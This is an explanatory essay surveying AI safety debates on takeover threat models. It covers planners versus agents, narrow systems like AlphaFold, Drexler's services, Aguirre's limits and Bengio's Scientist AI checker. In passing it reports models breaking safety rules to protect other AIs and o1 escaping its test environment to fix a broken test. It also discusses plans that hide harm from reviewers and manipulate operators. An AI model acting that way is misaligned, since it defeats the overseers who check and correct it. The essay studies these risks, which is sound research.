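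Nobody has measured these proportions, and no real AI picks plans at random. A model that learned from human writing will tend to suggest what people suggest, and few people would propose curing cancer by seizing the world's hospitals. But human examples are less help with decisive tasks, which go far beyond anything people have managed.

A design does no harm until somebody builds it. A bad plan is dangerous if reviewers miss the flaw or if the system can carry out the plan without them. An accidental flaw may be somewhere reviewers will look, but a system whose goal is to get a harmful plan approved will hide the harm where they are least likely to find it.

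### A planner with no goals of its own

Premise 4 assumes that a planner has goals, and Ngo questioned this. He described a system that reasons about how to achieve a goal without trying to achieve it. Given a situation and a goal, the system writes a plan but has no preference about whether anyone follows it. It would treat an invented situation the same way as a real one.

Yudkowsky agreed that this was coherent and said it would be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. One reason is that training might not produce it. Natural selection favored our ancestors only for passing on their genes, yet people care about many other things. A system that developers reward for planning in imaginary situations could likewise end up caring about the real one. A plan that would kill or mislead its reader in an imaginary situation might also do so in reality. Yudkowsky also said that the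 harmless version was only one line of code away from the dangerous one. If somebody gives the planner a description of the actual world and connects its output to machines, the result is a dangerous agent, even though nothing inside the planner has changed.

The blogger Scott Alexander reconstructed this part of the debate using an infinitely good text predictor. If a user gives it the opening of a paper that solves the alignment problem, it completes the paper with a correct solution. The predictor seems to have no plans of its own. But if the user gives it the opening of a story about what a malevolent superintelligence did in today's world, it has to work out what such a system would do, so it must contain an accurate model of a malevolent agent. Somebody could connect that model to the outside world. Alexander understood Yudkowsky to fear that training might make the connection by accident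 if acting like the agent earned more reward.

A planner can model an agent without being one, just as a novelist can work out what a murderer would do without wanting to kill anyone. A person, or an unlucky training run, would still have to add the line of code that turns the model into an agent. Ngo's planner would be very dangerous in the wrong hands, but premise 4 is about a different risk, that the system itself acts against careful developers. Given his reply, the argument also needs proof that training a strong planner will usually give it goals.

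Alexander noticed that the debate contained hardly any probabilities. It convinced him that a planner could turn into an agent, but he couldn't say whether the chance was 50 percent or 99 percent. When he asked, Yudkowsky told him that a plan that looks 99 percent sure to work, even to an excellent pessimist, has perhaps a 50 percent chance in real life. Yudkowsky put the chance for a loose optimist's plan below 1 percent. These are guesses, but a 50 percent chance for the most careful team would be much better than Yudkowsky's argument alone suggests.

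Ngo then suggested that a planner might not need to be completely free of goals. Perhaps developers could train it to spend 99 percent of its effort on the problem and only 1 percent on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. They might also limit it to giving a short outline. Yudkowsky replied that 1 percent would be fatal in a system clever enough to design molecular machines, and that the share would have to be so small that the system never finished a thought about killing its operators. He added that a computer can safely print a message telling Ngo to save the world, but a useful outline would have to contain something people couldn't find themselves, and finding it would take a powerful search.

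That last step doesn't necessarily follow. People carried heavy suitcases for decades after they had both suitcases and small wheels. Some good ideas are easy to understand once somebody has had them, and a system could find one by trying many combinations without being very good at planning. Such an idea might not be decisive, though, and Ngo didn't name one that would be.

### How general the first capable system has to be

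Ngo attacked premise 3 in the comments on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*. He replaced curing cancer in the argument with other tasks, including beating a chess grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, proving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers), founding a billion-dollar company, solving alignment, and taking over the galaxy. The argument reads equally well each time, but it is plainly false for chess. Chess programs search through moves for a way to win, and none of them has tried to take over anything. Ngo was willing to accept the argument for taking over the galaxy. But then some fact about the tasks must explain where the danger begins, and the argument leaves that fact out.

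One commenter suggested that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how closely it involves the real world. Chess is easy and isolated, while the Riemann hypothesis is hard but also isolated, so a safe system could probably prove it. Another commenter thought that a specialised program might build a billion-dollar company by trading shares, but that only a dangerous system could do it by selling a real product against strong competitors. This commenter wrote that it is not a large step from outwitting competitors to outwitting people in general. Ngo asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty and not at half of it or ten times as much, and nobody had an answer.

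Another commenter argued that even a chess task could go badly, because a very powerful general AI whose only aim was to be the best at chess might acquire resources and get rid of its opponents. Ngo replied that a highly capable agent with such an aim would do undesirable things whatever task people gave it, so the example is little evidence about the task itself. He wanted to know how much a system would have to pursue goals of its own if it were the *first* one able to do a given task. That is the right question for anyone looking for a level of capability that is useful enough to matter and still safe.

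Ngo hopes that, for at least one decisive task, the first system able to do it will pursue goals only weakly. His reason is that evolution shaped human brains far more for surviving and competing for power than for doing science. Genes can also carry very little knowledge, so each generation has to learn almost everything afresh, which favoured minds that could cope with new problems. AI developers can reward other things, so a system could be better than any scientist at research and still be worse than an ordinary politician at gaining power. Ngo expects this advantage to run out at some point, since a sufficiently general system could take over even if that wasn't what it did best.

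He supported the idea by observing that humans took over the world before they solved the Riemann hypothesis. A commenter pointed out that this may only show that humans cared more about other things. A fair comparison would require knowing how soon people would have solved the hypothesis if they had put their main effort into mathematics for thousands of years.

Yudkowsky agreed with Ngo that, in a broad sense, it would be easier to match Einstein at science than at taking over the world. But he thought that people who don't know what the two tasks have in common will overestimate the difference. Ngo answered that ignorance can also make people lump abilities together, and Yudkowsky agreed. For example, someone who had never heard of eyes and ears might assume that any creature able to see can also hear. Since ignorance can bias people in either direction, pointing to these biases doesn't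 settle how different the two tasks are.

They made more progress when they discussed particular kinds of work. Yudkowsky thought science was riskier than proving theorems, because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and design experiments to test them. Designing an experiment is a form of planning, since it means looking for actions that will produce informative results. A system that only analysed data from a particle collider, without having built or run it, would fall somewhere in between, and Yudkowsky accepted that this would be safer. But he knew of no pivotal act that used only this ability, so his objection to such systems concerned their usefulness.

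Ngo suggested another partial limit: training an agent only on tasks that last a few hours or days, so that it loses track of what it is doing if it runs for a month. Yudkowsky considered this sort of limit a sensible precaution. But he pointed out that one language model, trained on passages of roughly 380 tokens (short pieces of text), later handled passages of about 4,000. An AI may therefore exceed a limit that comes only from training by a factor of ten without anybody intending it.

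These examples make it hard to treat goal-pursuit as a single quantity that rises with ability. In *Context-dependent consequentialism*, a later forum discussion, one participant imagines a system that plans far ahead in chess but is less directed towards outcomes in other respects. If real systems are like that, premise 3 will hold for some pairs of abilities and not for others, and developers will have to test systems to find out which.

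### Christiano's answer

Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky's list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI systems will deliberately and permanently take control away from people. He also thinks that if extremely powerful misaligned systems were running on a server farm, people would have very little chance of staying in charge. He therefore accepts premise 4, and his disagreements are with the steps before it.

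He rejects the demand for a single decisive task. AI systems could help with alignment research, demonstrate convincingly how dangerous misaligned AI is, and use up opportunities that a hostile AI might otherwise use to grow. Ngo had also suggested demonstrations, as well as monitoring AI projects so that the United States and China could work together without fearing a secret race. Yudkowsky thought that effective monitoring was politically unrealistic, and that arguments strong enough to move world leaders would amount to superhuman manipulation. But a demonstration can also persuade people without manipulating them, by showing them something true, such as an AI's ability to break into a power station in a test that outsiders can repeat.

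Christiano also expects that before any AI can overpower humanity with molecular machines, other AI systems will have either killed people in more boring ways or made human research and development far more productive. This weakens premise 1, because a task that people can't do today may be possible for them after ten years of help from weaker, safer systems. Yudkowsky's gap between what people can do and what dangerous AI can do looks empty partly because he treats human ability as fixed.

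Against premises 2 and 3, Christiano suggests that the first systems to transform technology will learn on small tasks with quick feedback and then work together on large projects, at first alongside many people. A project to design molecular machines would then resemble the work of an engineering company more than that of a lone genius, and no single system would have to find the whole plan. One commenter, who agreed with most of the post, thought Christiano had missed the point of Yudkowsky's argument about training. On this commenter's reading, a system that practises on small tasks will either stay too weak for the large one or learn the general core of intelligence and become dangerous. Christiano's proposal offers a third possibility, in which the strength comes from how the systems work together.

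Soares had anticipated something like this, and argued that an AI and a group of people who keep revising a plan together are still carrying out a plan, with the same tendency to overcome obstacles. That may be so, but such a group is easier to stop because its parts have to send each other requests and results. People can read these and refuse to pass them on, at least while the work is slow enough to follow.

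Christiano also argues that in almost every field of research and development, checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it. Better checking could help even if nearly all the plans are harmful. In the example with 100,000 plans, if reviewers mistakenly approved one harmful plan in 100,000 instead of one in a hundred, they would approve 100 harmless plans and about one harmful one. But most experience of checking comes from work whose authors wanted it to succeed, and checking is harder when the author wants the work to fail later.

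Yudkowsky expects any system capable of a pivotal act to be very good at manipulating people too. Christiano replies that a mind with a human-like pattern of abilities would become superhuman at research and at persuasion at about the same time, and that either could come first. Developers can make research more likely to come first by training mainly on it and building tools for it. Large numbers of AI systems would also cooperate on research, whereas a system trying to win over a person would often be working alone. Christiano's reply denies premise 3 for research and persuasion, the two abilities that matter most in Yudkowsky's story.

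Christiano admits that he states most of his disagreements without arguing for them, so his reply mostly describes an alternative to Yudkowsky's scenario rather than refuting it. It also relies on capable systems arriving gradually enough for people to use them. A comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* warns that it may be hard to stop at a system that can do research by itself but is not yet much more competent than people, the kind of system many of these plans require.

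The argument does not prove that no window exists for decisive tasks, because premise 1 depends on how the task is defined and nobody has established premise 3. It is stronger in a narrower case, where one developer has a few months to achieve something enormous with one very capable system. That leaves no time for weaker systems to improve human abilities, or for reviewers to practise on less important plans.

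### Mathematics as a test

Progress in mathematics since 2021 has provided some evidence about premise 3. Yudkowsky considered theorem proving one of the best candidates for a narrow approach, so one might have expected to find evidence against his view there. He thought that a shallow system with a huge memory for patterns in proofs might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach, provided an outer program directed its search, as in AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for playing board games. If general systems have done better even at theorem proving, that counts in favour of premise 3.

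In 2024 the specialised systems were ahead. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (Google DeepMind, 2024) reported the results of two programs on that year's Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's method of learning, and wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the programs took up to three days on some of them, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours. AlphaProof was close to the kind of mathematician Yudkowsky had described three years earlier.

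A year later, general language models did better. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad, for 35 points and a gold-medal score. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limit. The contest's markers graded Gemini's answers, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's. Google had given its model extra training on mathematical solutions and some general advice about Olympiad problems, so it was partly specialised for the task. The problems also change every year, so the 35 points are only roughly comparable with the previous year's 28.

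General models have since moved from contest problems to research, if the theorems by amateurs that *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* describes are typical. This is one mathematician's account, so it is weaker evidence than graded contest results.

This record supports Yudkowsky's claim that the easiest way to get a very capable system is to build a general one, but it doesn't show that the work requires generality. Companies have strong commercial reasons to prefer a model they can sell for many purposes, and nobody knows how far a specialised prover would have got with the same money. Yudkowsky also suspected in 2021 that larger versions of GPT-3 would not come close to superintelligence before some other kind of AI ended the world. The new mathematical models are descendants of GPT-3, but developers have since added a lot of training by reward, so it is hard to say how much their success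 counts against him.

The scores are much weaker evidence about danger. A proof is right or wrong whatever people think of it, so a model can find one without predicting how anybody will react. A model that is brilliant at proofs might be hopeless at running a shop for a month. The general models on sale also write programs and operate computers, but developers deliberately trained them to program as well as to do mathematics, so nobody can tell whether either skill would have produced the other. A more informative experiment would train a model on mathematics and almost nothing else until it surpassed the best human mathematicians, and then measure how quickly it learned to plan and persuade.

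## Narrow superhuman systems and tools without goals

In the scenario that Bostrom takes from Yudkowsky, a hostile AI works out how proteins fold, then orders DNA and tricks a stranger into mixing it. DeepMind's AlphaFold can now do much of the first step better than any person, but it can't do the other steps. It is the best evidence that a system can be far beyond people in one domain and still be no threat to them.

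### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring that shape in the laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind announced in 2020 and released in 2021, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids.

1. An ordinary search program collects similar proteins from other species and lines up their sequences. If two positions tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a mutation at one of them often does harm unless the other changes to fit.
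2. A neural network works on two tables, one for the lined-up sequences and one with an entry for every pair of positions, and uses each to improve the other. The entries for pairs have to make geometrical sense. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C.
3. Another part of the network places each amino acid in three-dimensional space. The system then repeats the process a few times, starting from its previous answer.
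4. The output is a list of atom positions, with a score from 0 to 100 for how reliable the prediction is at each point in the chain.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 protein shapes from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that experimenters have been adding to since 1971. In a 2020 contest on proteins whose shapes the organisers kept secret, AlphaFold's typical error along the backbone of the chain was about one ångström, roughly the width of an atom. The next best group's error was nearly three times as large.

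DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute have since put more than 200 million predicted protein shapes in a free database. Experimenters had measured about 200,000 in half a century. DeepMind says more than three million researchers had used AlphaFold by the end of 2025. Many biologists now start from a prediction and test it in the laboratory. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins attach to DNA and to small molecules such as drugs. Two of AlphaFold's developers shared that year's Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

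People still do most of the work around the prediction. Andrea Pauli's group in Vienna, for example, wanted to know how a sperm attaches to an egg. They used AlphaFold to search a large number of sperm proteins for ones that might fit together, and it picked out one called Tmem81. When the researchers removed the gene for it from zebrafish and mice, the males were infertile. AlphaFold saved them a long search, but people chose the question, decided which proteins to compare and ran the experiment that confirmed the result. Researchers also can't tell from a protein's shape whether a drug aimed at it will help patients, and clinical trials still take years.

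The usefulness threshold for predicting protein shapes is therefore well below the danger threshold, so the strong version of the dilemma is false. Even if AlphaFold had bad goals, it could only output wrong coordinates, which researchers would eventually discover in the laboratory. People can misuse tools that design biological molecules, but that danger comes from the knowledge built into the tools and from who has access to them.

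How far the example extends is less clear. AlphaFold's problem had a definite answer, a free archive of 170,000 solved examples and an easy way to score each attempt. Few important problems have all three, and no similar archive exists for a problem like stopping a reckless AI project.

### Systems confined to mathematics

In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, Sarma and Hay (2017) distinguish a general oracle, which answers any question, from what they call a domain-specific oracle, which people or other programs consult on one subject. Their main example comes from mathematics, where questions have definite answers. It is the computer algebra system, a program that does the sort of algebra and calculus a physicist might do on paper. They expected such programs to become very powerful by the time anyone builds a superintelligence, and wanted researchers to make them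 trustworthy before then.

Sarma and Hay propose joining computer algebra programs to interactive theorem provers, which check every step of a proof against fixed axioms. Provers are reliable but slow to work with, and they are poor at simplifying formulas. As an example of a proof that neither program could finish alone, Sarma and Hay describe one showing that *n*⁵ ≤ 5ⁿ for every whole number *n* from 5 upwards. The prover sets up an argument by induction, which requires showing that the claim holds at *n* = 5, where the two sides are equal, and that if it holds for one number it holds for the next. The algebra program expands (*n* + 1)⁵, which is needed to complete the second step.

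The weak point is the algebra program. Suppose a user asks it to solve (*x* − 1)²/(*x* − 1) = 0. If the program simplifies first, it will reduce the left side to *x* − 1 and answer *x* = 1, although the original expression is 0/0 there and therefore undefined. A physicist would probably notice. But Sarma and Hay worry that a larger and cleverer system containing such a program could use the flaw to support answers that people can't verify. The safest remedy is to rebuild the algebra inside the prover, so that the prover justifies every simplification, but existing algebra programs took hundreds of person-years to build. An easier remedy is to flag each step that relied on algebra and trust the result less.

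A sound checker takes away one way for the larger system that uses it to deceive people. This raises the larger system's danger threshold without making it less able. Sarma and Hay also expected algebra programs and provers to last longer than question-answering systems based on ordinary language. General language models have since overtaken specialised systems at finding proofs, so narrow programs are now more valuable for checking proofs than for finding them, and they can check proofs safely however capable the proof-finder becomes.

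### Drexler's services

AlphaFold and the algebra programs are safe partly because they do so few things. Other researchers want the full usefulness of general AI without building a general agent. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes getting it from a large collection of systems, each providing one service, which he calls comprehensive AI services. The collection is general because one of its services is developing new services.

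Suppose a hospital wants software to plan its nurses' shifts, and none exists. One system interprets the request and asks about anything unclear. Another suggests designs, a third builds and tests them, and a fourth predicts which results people would object to. The product only plans shifts. The systems that built it don't run inside it, and it can't rebuild itself. To improve it, the developers collect reports from every hospital that uses it and release a new version.

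Drexler thinks that people who fear superintelligence confuse the ability to learn with the ability to perform, which AI development keeps separate. When a person learns a skill, the same person then performs it, but developers can use a powerful learning process to produce a fixed program that learns nothing more. So AI could improve rapidly, even to the point of an intelligence explosion, through a research process made of many parts, without any single system improving itself.

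Drexler doesn't require an AI's knowledge to be narrow. A translation service might do better if it knew psychology, history and engineering at a superhuman level, and he thinks it could still be safe because its job ends once it has turned one text into another. Training that rewards both quality and efficiency would remove any computation that doesn't help with the translation. Drexler writes that well-optimised components will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination." His argument is about what training gives a system any reason to work out, which is very different from Bostrom's worry about what an AI that knows only peptide chemistry could work out from its information.

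The design is meant to raise the danger threshold without reducing usefulness. Developers can also limit what each part knows, restore it to an earlier state, or have independently built systems criticise one another's proposals. Drexler argues that once all this is available, a self-improving general agent would offer "no compelling value" over the services, so nobody would have a strong practical reason to build one.

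The report came out just before the technology changed. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a forum post by someone who still accepts much of the report, says the report suggested that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task. Instead, companies mostly train one very large model, called a foundation model, on a huge range of material and then adapt it to thousands of jobs. Four years after the report, Drexler applied his proposal to these models in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He still treated general intelligence as something a flexible system of services can have.

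Much current software fits Drexler's description of AI services. A company can use one copy of a language model to write a program, a second to test it and a third to look for security holes, and each copy's job ends when it returns its answer. But the copies share a set of abilities far wider than any of their jobs. A copy assigned to translate can still write programs, because training has not removed everything irrelevant to translation. The copies probably share weaknesses too, so having one check another is less reliable than the independent checking Drexler wanted. Current software arranges work as he described, but it mostly lacks the narrow components that were supposed to make the arrangement safe.

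### When services add up to an agent

Suppose a shop links four services. One predicts what customers will buy, another writes advertisements, and a third spends the budget. The fourth compares versions of the other three and replaces those that bring in less profit. None of them plans beyond its own task, yet the system as a whole will keep whatever raises profit, which may include misleading advertisements. If the spending service can buy computing power, and more computing power raises profit, the system will acquire more. An outside observer would find it natural to describe the shop's software as an agent that wants money.

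Drexler accepts that there is no clear line between agents and other systems, and that linked services might develop risky, agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. He asks for more research on when this happens, and says that systems people deliberately build to make as much money as possible pose an especially difficult problem.

The shop's loop still differs from a single planner with the same aim. Its parts have to pass each other forecasts, texts and payments, and the owner can read these or require a signature before any purchase of computing power. No single part needs to understand the whole, so a plan to deceive the owner would have to emerge from trial and error over many rounds, which should make it slower to develop and easier to catch. But signing every purchase takes time, and a busy owner will be tempted to drop the requirement. The services are safer than an agent largely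 because people check what passes between them, so the proposal's safety depends on people being willing to keep doing so.

Drexler also admits that good services would make general agents easier to build, and he expects somebody to build them unless others prevent it. He hopes that by then the services will have helped people understand the control problem and defend themselves.

### High on two scales but not on three

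The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants rules against general agents, rather than relying on developers to lose interest in them. In *Keep the Future Human*, he rates systems on autonomy, generality and intelligence, and would permit high levels of each but not all three together.

| High on | Example | What would make it riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | AlphaFold | A user who wants to do harm |
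| Intelligence and autonomy | A self-driving car | Giving it tasks outside driving |
| Intelligence and generality | A chatbot that only answers questions | Connecting it to tools and letting it run |
| Autonomy and generality | A clumsy household robot | Replacing its software with something cleverer |

As in the earlier example with chemistry and persuasion, developers avoid the danger by keeping one score low. Aguirre's scheme leaves the usefulness threshold unchanged and tries to keep everyone's systems from reaching the dangerous combination of high scores, partly by limiting computing power.

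The permitted systems already exist, but the most valuable pair, intelligence and generality, is also the easiest to turn into the forbidden combination. An owner can't make a self-driving car general by changing a setting. But to turn a chatbot that can already plan a business into the forbidden combination, someone needs only a short program that passes its suggestions to a web browser and reports back what happened. That program is Yudkowsky's missing line of code. A rule can forbid people to write it, but to enforce the rule, inspectors would have to check how people use the model as well as the model itself.

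### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build a highly intelligent, general AI that has no goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call it Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that an AI can escape human control only if it has all three pillars of agency: intelligence, goal-directedness, and affordances (the actions it can take). Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and it would have almost no affordances because it could only report probabilities.

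It has two parts. A world model proposes theories that explain the data, and an inference machine uses the theories to answer questions. Both parts follow Bayes' rule. Given the data *D*, the weight of a theory *T* is proportional to

*P*(*D* | *T*) × 2^(−*L*),

where the first factor measures how well the theory fits and *L* is the theory's length in bits, so that simpler theories start with an advantage. The answer to a question is then the average of what all the theories predict, according to their weights.

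This matters most when the theories make different predictions about danger. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, one 10 bits long and the other 13. The shorter gets 8/9 of the weight and the longer 1/9. Somebody asks whether a proposed chemical process will poison a river. The chance is zero under the shorter theory and 90 percent under the longer, so the machine outputs the weighted average, 10 percent. Ordinary training can produce a system that uses only one of the explanations that fit, and if that were the shorter theory, the system would output zero.

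Bengio and his co-authors think that the goals of today's models come partly from imitating people, who lie and want to survive. A model that learns to continue human writing may learn to do the same. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that this could explain why some models have broken safety rules to protect other AIs, even though doing so didn't help with the user's task. Scientist AI would treat a sentence in its training data as evidence that somebody wrote it, and would have to estimate separately whether the sentence is true. If a politician claims that a bridge is safe, for example, the system should consider possible reasons why a politician might say so.

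The 2025 paper describes three jobs for such a system: helping human scientists, checking what other AIs propose to do, and helping to design safer superintelligent systems. A scientist can use it to choose experiments without giving it a goal. The system supplies the probabilities of competing theories, and a simple calculation ranks the experiments by how much they are likely to teach. Growing a crystal, for example, will teach the scientist a lot if theories that predict it will turn blue and theories that predict red each have half the probability, but very little if nearly all the probability is on blue.

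*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea into a more formal argument. Its central requirement is that training be consequence-invariant, meaning that developers may correct the predictor for explaining a fixed set of data badly but may never reward it for what happened after somebody acted on its answer. Rewarding the predictor for the effects of its forecasts could teach it to bring those effects about, so consequence-invariant training excludes such rewards.

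A separate program releases or withholds each answer. It uses the predictor to estimate the chance of a particular harm in each case, then compares the logarithms of the odds. Suppose the chance is 1 in 10,000 if the program withholds the answer and 1 in 1,000 if it releases it. Releasing the answer would raise the log-odds by about 2.3, so a program with a limit of 1 would withhold it.

The paper then proves that, if its assumptions hold, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause a disaster that gets past this check, a predictor would have to understate the risk in a coordinated way across many questions. Very few of the ways a predictor can be wrong are coordinated like this, and nothing in the training favours them. For example, suppose a disaster requires 20 separate underestimates, each of which happens by accident one time in ten. If the accidents are independent,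 the chance of all 20 is 1 in 10²⁰.

This depends on how independent the errors are. A single gap in the data, such as a kind of accident nobody has written about, could produce all 20 underestimates. Bengio and colleagues set aside harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data and harm from people who misuse an honest predictor. They argue only that the predictor won't turn against its users by itself. Yudkowsky worries most about this part of the problem, and he pointed out that training might give a planner goals of its own. Their argument answers him better than Ngo's description of a goalless planner did, because it specifies which kinds of training to avoid.

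It doesn't remove his other objection, that a user could easily turn such a machine into an agent. The 2025 paper acknowledges this and proposes having another copy of Scientist AI check the questions and answers. But someone who steals the system can leave out the checker, so Bengio and colleagues say that laws and treaties are also necessary.

Using Scientist AI to supervise agents raises the danger threshold for those agents, since they would have to be more capable to cause harm without the checker noticing. It also raises the usefulness threshold, because a checker has to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. In an example from *AI Safety*, an agent proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates what the patch will do, and independent tests and operational controls add protection in case the estimate is wrong.

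The strongest safety argument applies to a system that its designers haven't yet shown how to build. In 2025 they said their methods for finding theories had worked only in particular domains and on theories short enough for small networks to write out. As a first step they planned to adapt an existing frontier model into a checker, which would give weaker assurances than training a new system from scratch. The 2026 paper specifies what the program that separates claims from facts must achieve, but doesn't give a finished method for achieving it.

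### Gwern's case for agents

Even a perfect tool might not survive competition. Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems that only give information will lose to agents, which take actions, because agents are worth more money and become more intelligent.

He is replying to Karnofsky, who had distinguished tools from agents. Both calculate which action would best achieve some result, but a tool displays the answer, as Google Maps displays a route, and an agent carries it out. On this view, anyone who can build the agent can easily build the tool.

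The economic argument against tools is that waiting for a person's approval slows them down. If approval takes up half the time a decision needs, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the speed of the whole process. At first the person also contributes judgement, but this may not last. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, grandmasters once chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the human only picked among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, Gwern says, games were increasingly decided by human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People also want a route only so that they can arrive, and would prefer a car that takes them there.

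Gwern's less familiar argument, about intelligence, is that a system learns faster if it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a laboratory wants to find, to the nearest milligram, the dose between 0 and 1,000 milligrams at which a drug starts to kill bacteria. If it picks doses at random, it will need on the order of a thousand tests. A system that can choose each dose after seeing the last result can start at 500 and keep halving the range, which takes only ten tests. Gwern finds the same advantage at every level of AI. Networks do better when they can choose which parts of an input to concentrate on and how long to compute, and when other programs choose their training examples and design. The first AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, learned to predict the moves of human players, then surpassed them by practising against itself.

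Gwern adds that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, because it can choose to only answer questions. This is true if the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. But the argument is about the best possible systems, and a buyer also has to bear the risk that an agent does something terrible.

The larger weakness in Gwern's argument is that "action" covers very different things. A network that chooses to re-examine a blurry part of a photograph has no preference about the world outside the photograph. The program that halves the range of doses has a goal only in the loose sense that it works to narrow the range, and a laboratory technician can run each test for it. Such choices make a system more intelligent without giving it the kind of goal that premise 4 in Yudkowsky's argument requires. AlphaFold also learned mainly from a fixed archive and still surpassed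 every rival, although human experimenters had spent decades deciding what to put in the archive. Gwern shows that choosing is useful, but not that a system has to care what happens to people in order to choose well.

*Tools want to become agents*, a short post in the same spirit, argues that a tool asked for the best plan might recommend putting itself in charge. The best plan makes good use of every available resource, and the AI is the most intelligent resource the user has. The user can see this recommendation and refuse it, so it is less worrying than a hidden trick. But if the plan would work best, people who refuse it will do worse than those who accept it.

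### What companies have chosen

Gwern's economic prediction has held up well. At the start of 2025, Bengio and colleagues described general agents as the main aim of the leading AI companies. That January OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, and in February Anthropic released Claude Code, which edits and runs programs. In 2026 companies routinely sell models that do long computer tasks with little supervision. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the simplest explanation, which is that users want agents and selling them makes business sense.

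This counts against Drexler's claim that general agents would offer no compelling value, since customers evidently see some. He could reply that an agent that spends an afternoon repairing a program and then stops provides a bounded service, and that his model always allowed for such agents. That seems right for much of what companies sell. It is less convincing for an agent that can take on almost any task and decides for itself how to do it, because he expected people to get that breadth by combining specialised parts.

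The evidence on Gwern's other argument is mixed. Language models got much of their knowledge from predicting a fixed collection of text, which is tool-like training. Developers then improved them at mathematics and programming by letting them try many solutions and rewarding the ones that worked. The improvement from practice fits Gwern's expectation, but the models had already learned a great deal from training in which they chose nothing.

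The same webpage argues that engineers can't keep a system tool-like just by wanting to, because training for effectiveness also makes it more driven. It mentions a test in which OpenAI's model o1 found that part of the test was broken, got out of its test environment and fixed the broken part. One case can't show how often this happens, and a model can be persistent without having lasting goals of its own. A predictor that could only report probabilities would have no way to do what o1 did.

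Some buyers may still choose tools despite the commercial pressure to use agents. Gwern expects regulation and fear of rare disasters to slow the adoption of agents in some places. A hospital may prefer a program that recommends a dose to one that injects it, even if the second is a little better on average, because somebody has to answer for the mistakes. But a safe tool that is only nearly as good as an agent is unlikely to replace agents unless somebody forbids them or makes their owners pay for the harm they do. The alternative is to sell the tool as a part that makes agents safer, which is Scientist AI's best commercial chance.

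### Which bars these systems clear

By ordinary standards, AlphaFold and algebra programs are easily useful enough to matter, and a good translation service would be too. We can see that narrow systems are worth having without settling the argument about general agents.

AlphaFold does nothing to meet the safety bar, which requires real help in making later systems safe. Theorem provers can help where engineers can state exactly what a program must do, and Sarma and Hay hoped they would prove parts of an AI system correct. But nobody can yet write "doesn't deceive people" as a theorem. Scientist AI is meant to meet this bar by forecasting harm, and a trustworthy forecast would be valuable to anyone running agents. It is still only a plan, but it would clear the bar comfortably if it works as its designers hope.

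None of them meets the pivotal bar. Drexler comes closest to claiming to meet it when he argues that a world with very strong AI security services could withstand hostile superintelligent agents that arrive later. His proposal resembles Critch's immune system and has the same weakness, since governments and companies would have to install the defences everywhere before the agents appear. Aguirre's scheme could also take the world out of danger, but it would do so through its rule against general agents. The permitted tools would make that rule easier to live with.

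This matters because many people will oppose a ban that takes away every benefit of AI. If patients can still get new drugs developed with systems like AlphaFold, governments have less reason to break the agreement.

### Using narrow AI to improve people

Some people who reject general AI see a more ambitious use for narrow systems. Yudkowsky and Soares have suggested that humanity should stop building ever stronger AI and instead try to make people more intelligent, so that they can later solve AI safety. In a 2023 *Time* article calling for a worldwide halt, Yudkowsky wrote that he might allow one exception, for AI trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology. Developers could not train it on internet text and would have to stop before it began to talk or plan.

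A biomedical system might help by predicting what a genetic variant does in the brain, or by designing a molecule that carries a treatment into the right cells. Neither task obviously requires the system to understand politics or its own developers. Like the narrow AI for copying brains that Carlsmith considers, it would leave the hardest thinking to minds that people have more reason to trust. This avoids the dilemma because the AI does only the biology, and the improved people do the work that seemed to require a dangerous planner.

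The obvious problem is that the plan would take a long time. If the improvement has to happen before birth, the new researchers won't be ready for more than twenty years. Treatments for adults could work sooner, but nobody has one that makes a healthy person much more intelligent, and testing one on people would be slow and morally difficult. AlphaFold made one early step in biology much faster but did not shorten clinical trials. If Yudkowsky is right that other developers catch up within two years, the plan works only if somebody has first stopped them for much longer than that.

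A treaty would also have to say which systems qualify. Joe Rogero, who thinks any AI able to make real progress on alignment would already be dangerously capable, wrote in 2025 that he might support narrow AI for human enhancement if a treaty could specify it without leaving enormous loopholes. He thought this might be possible. He also pointed out that people can work on enhancement without AI, which weakens the case for taking the risk.

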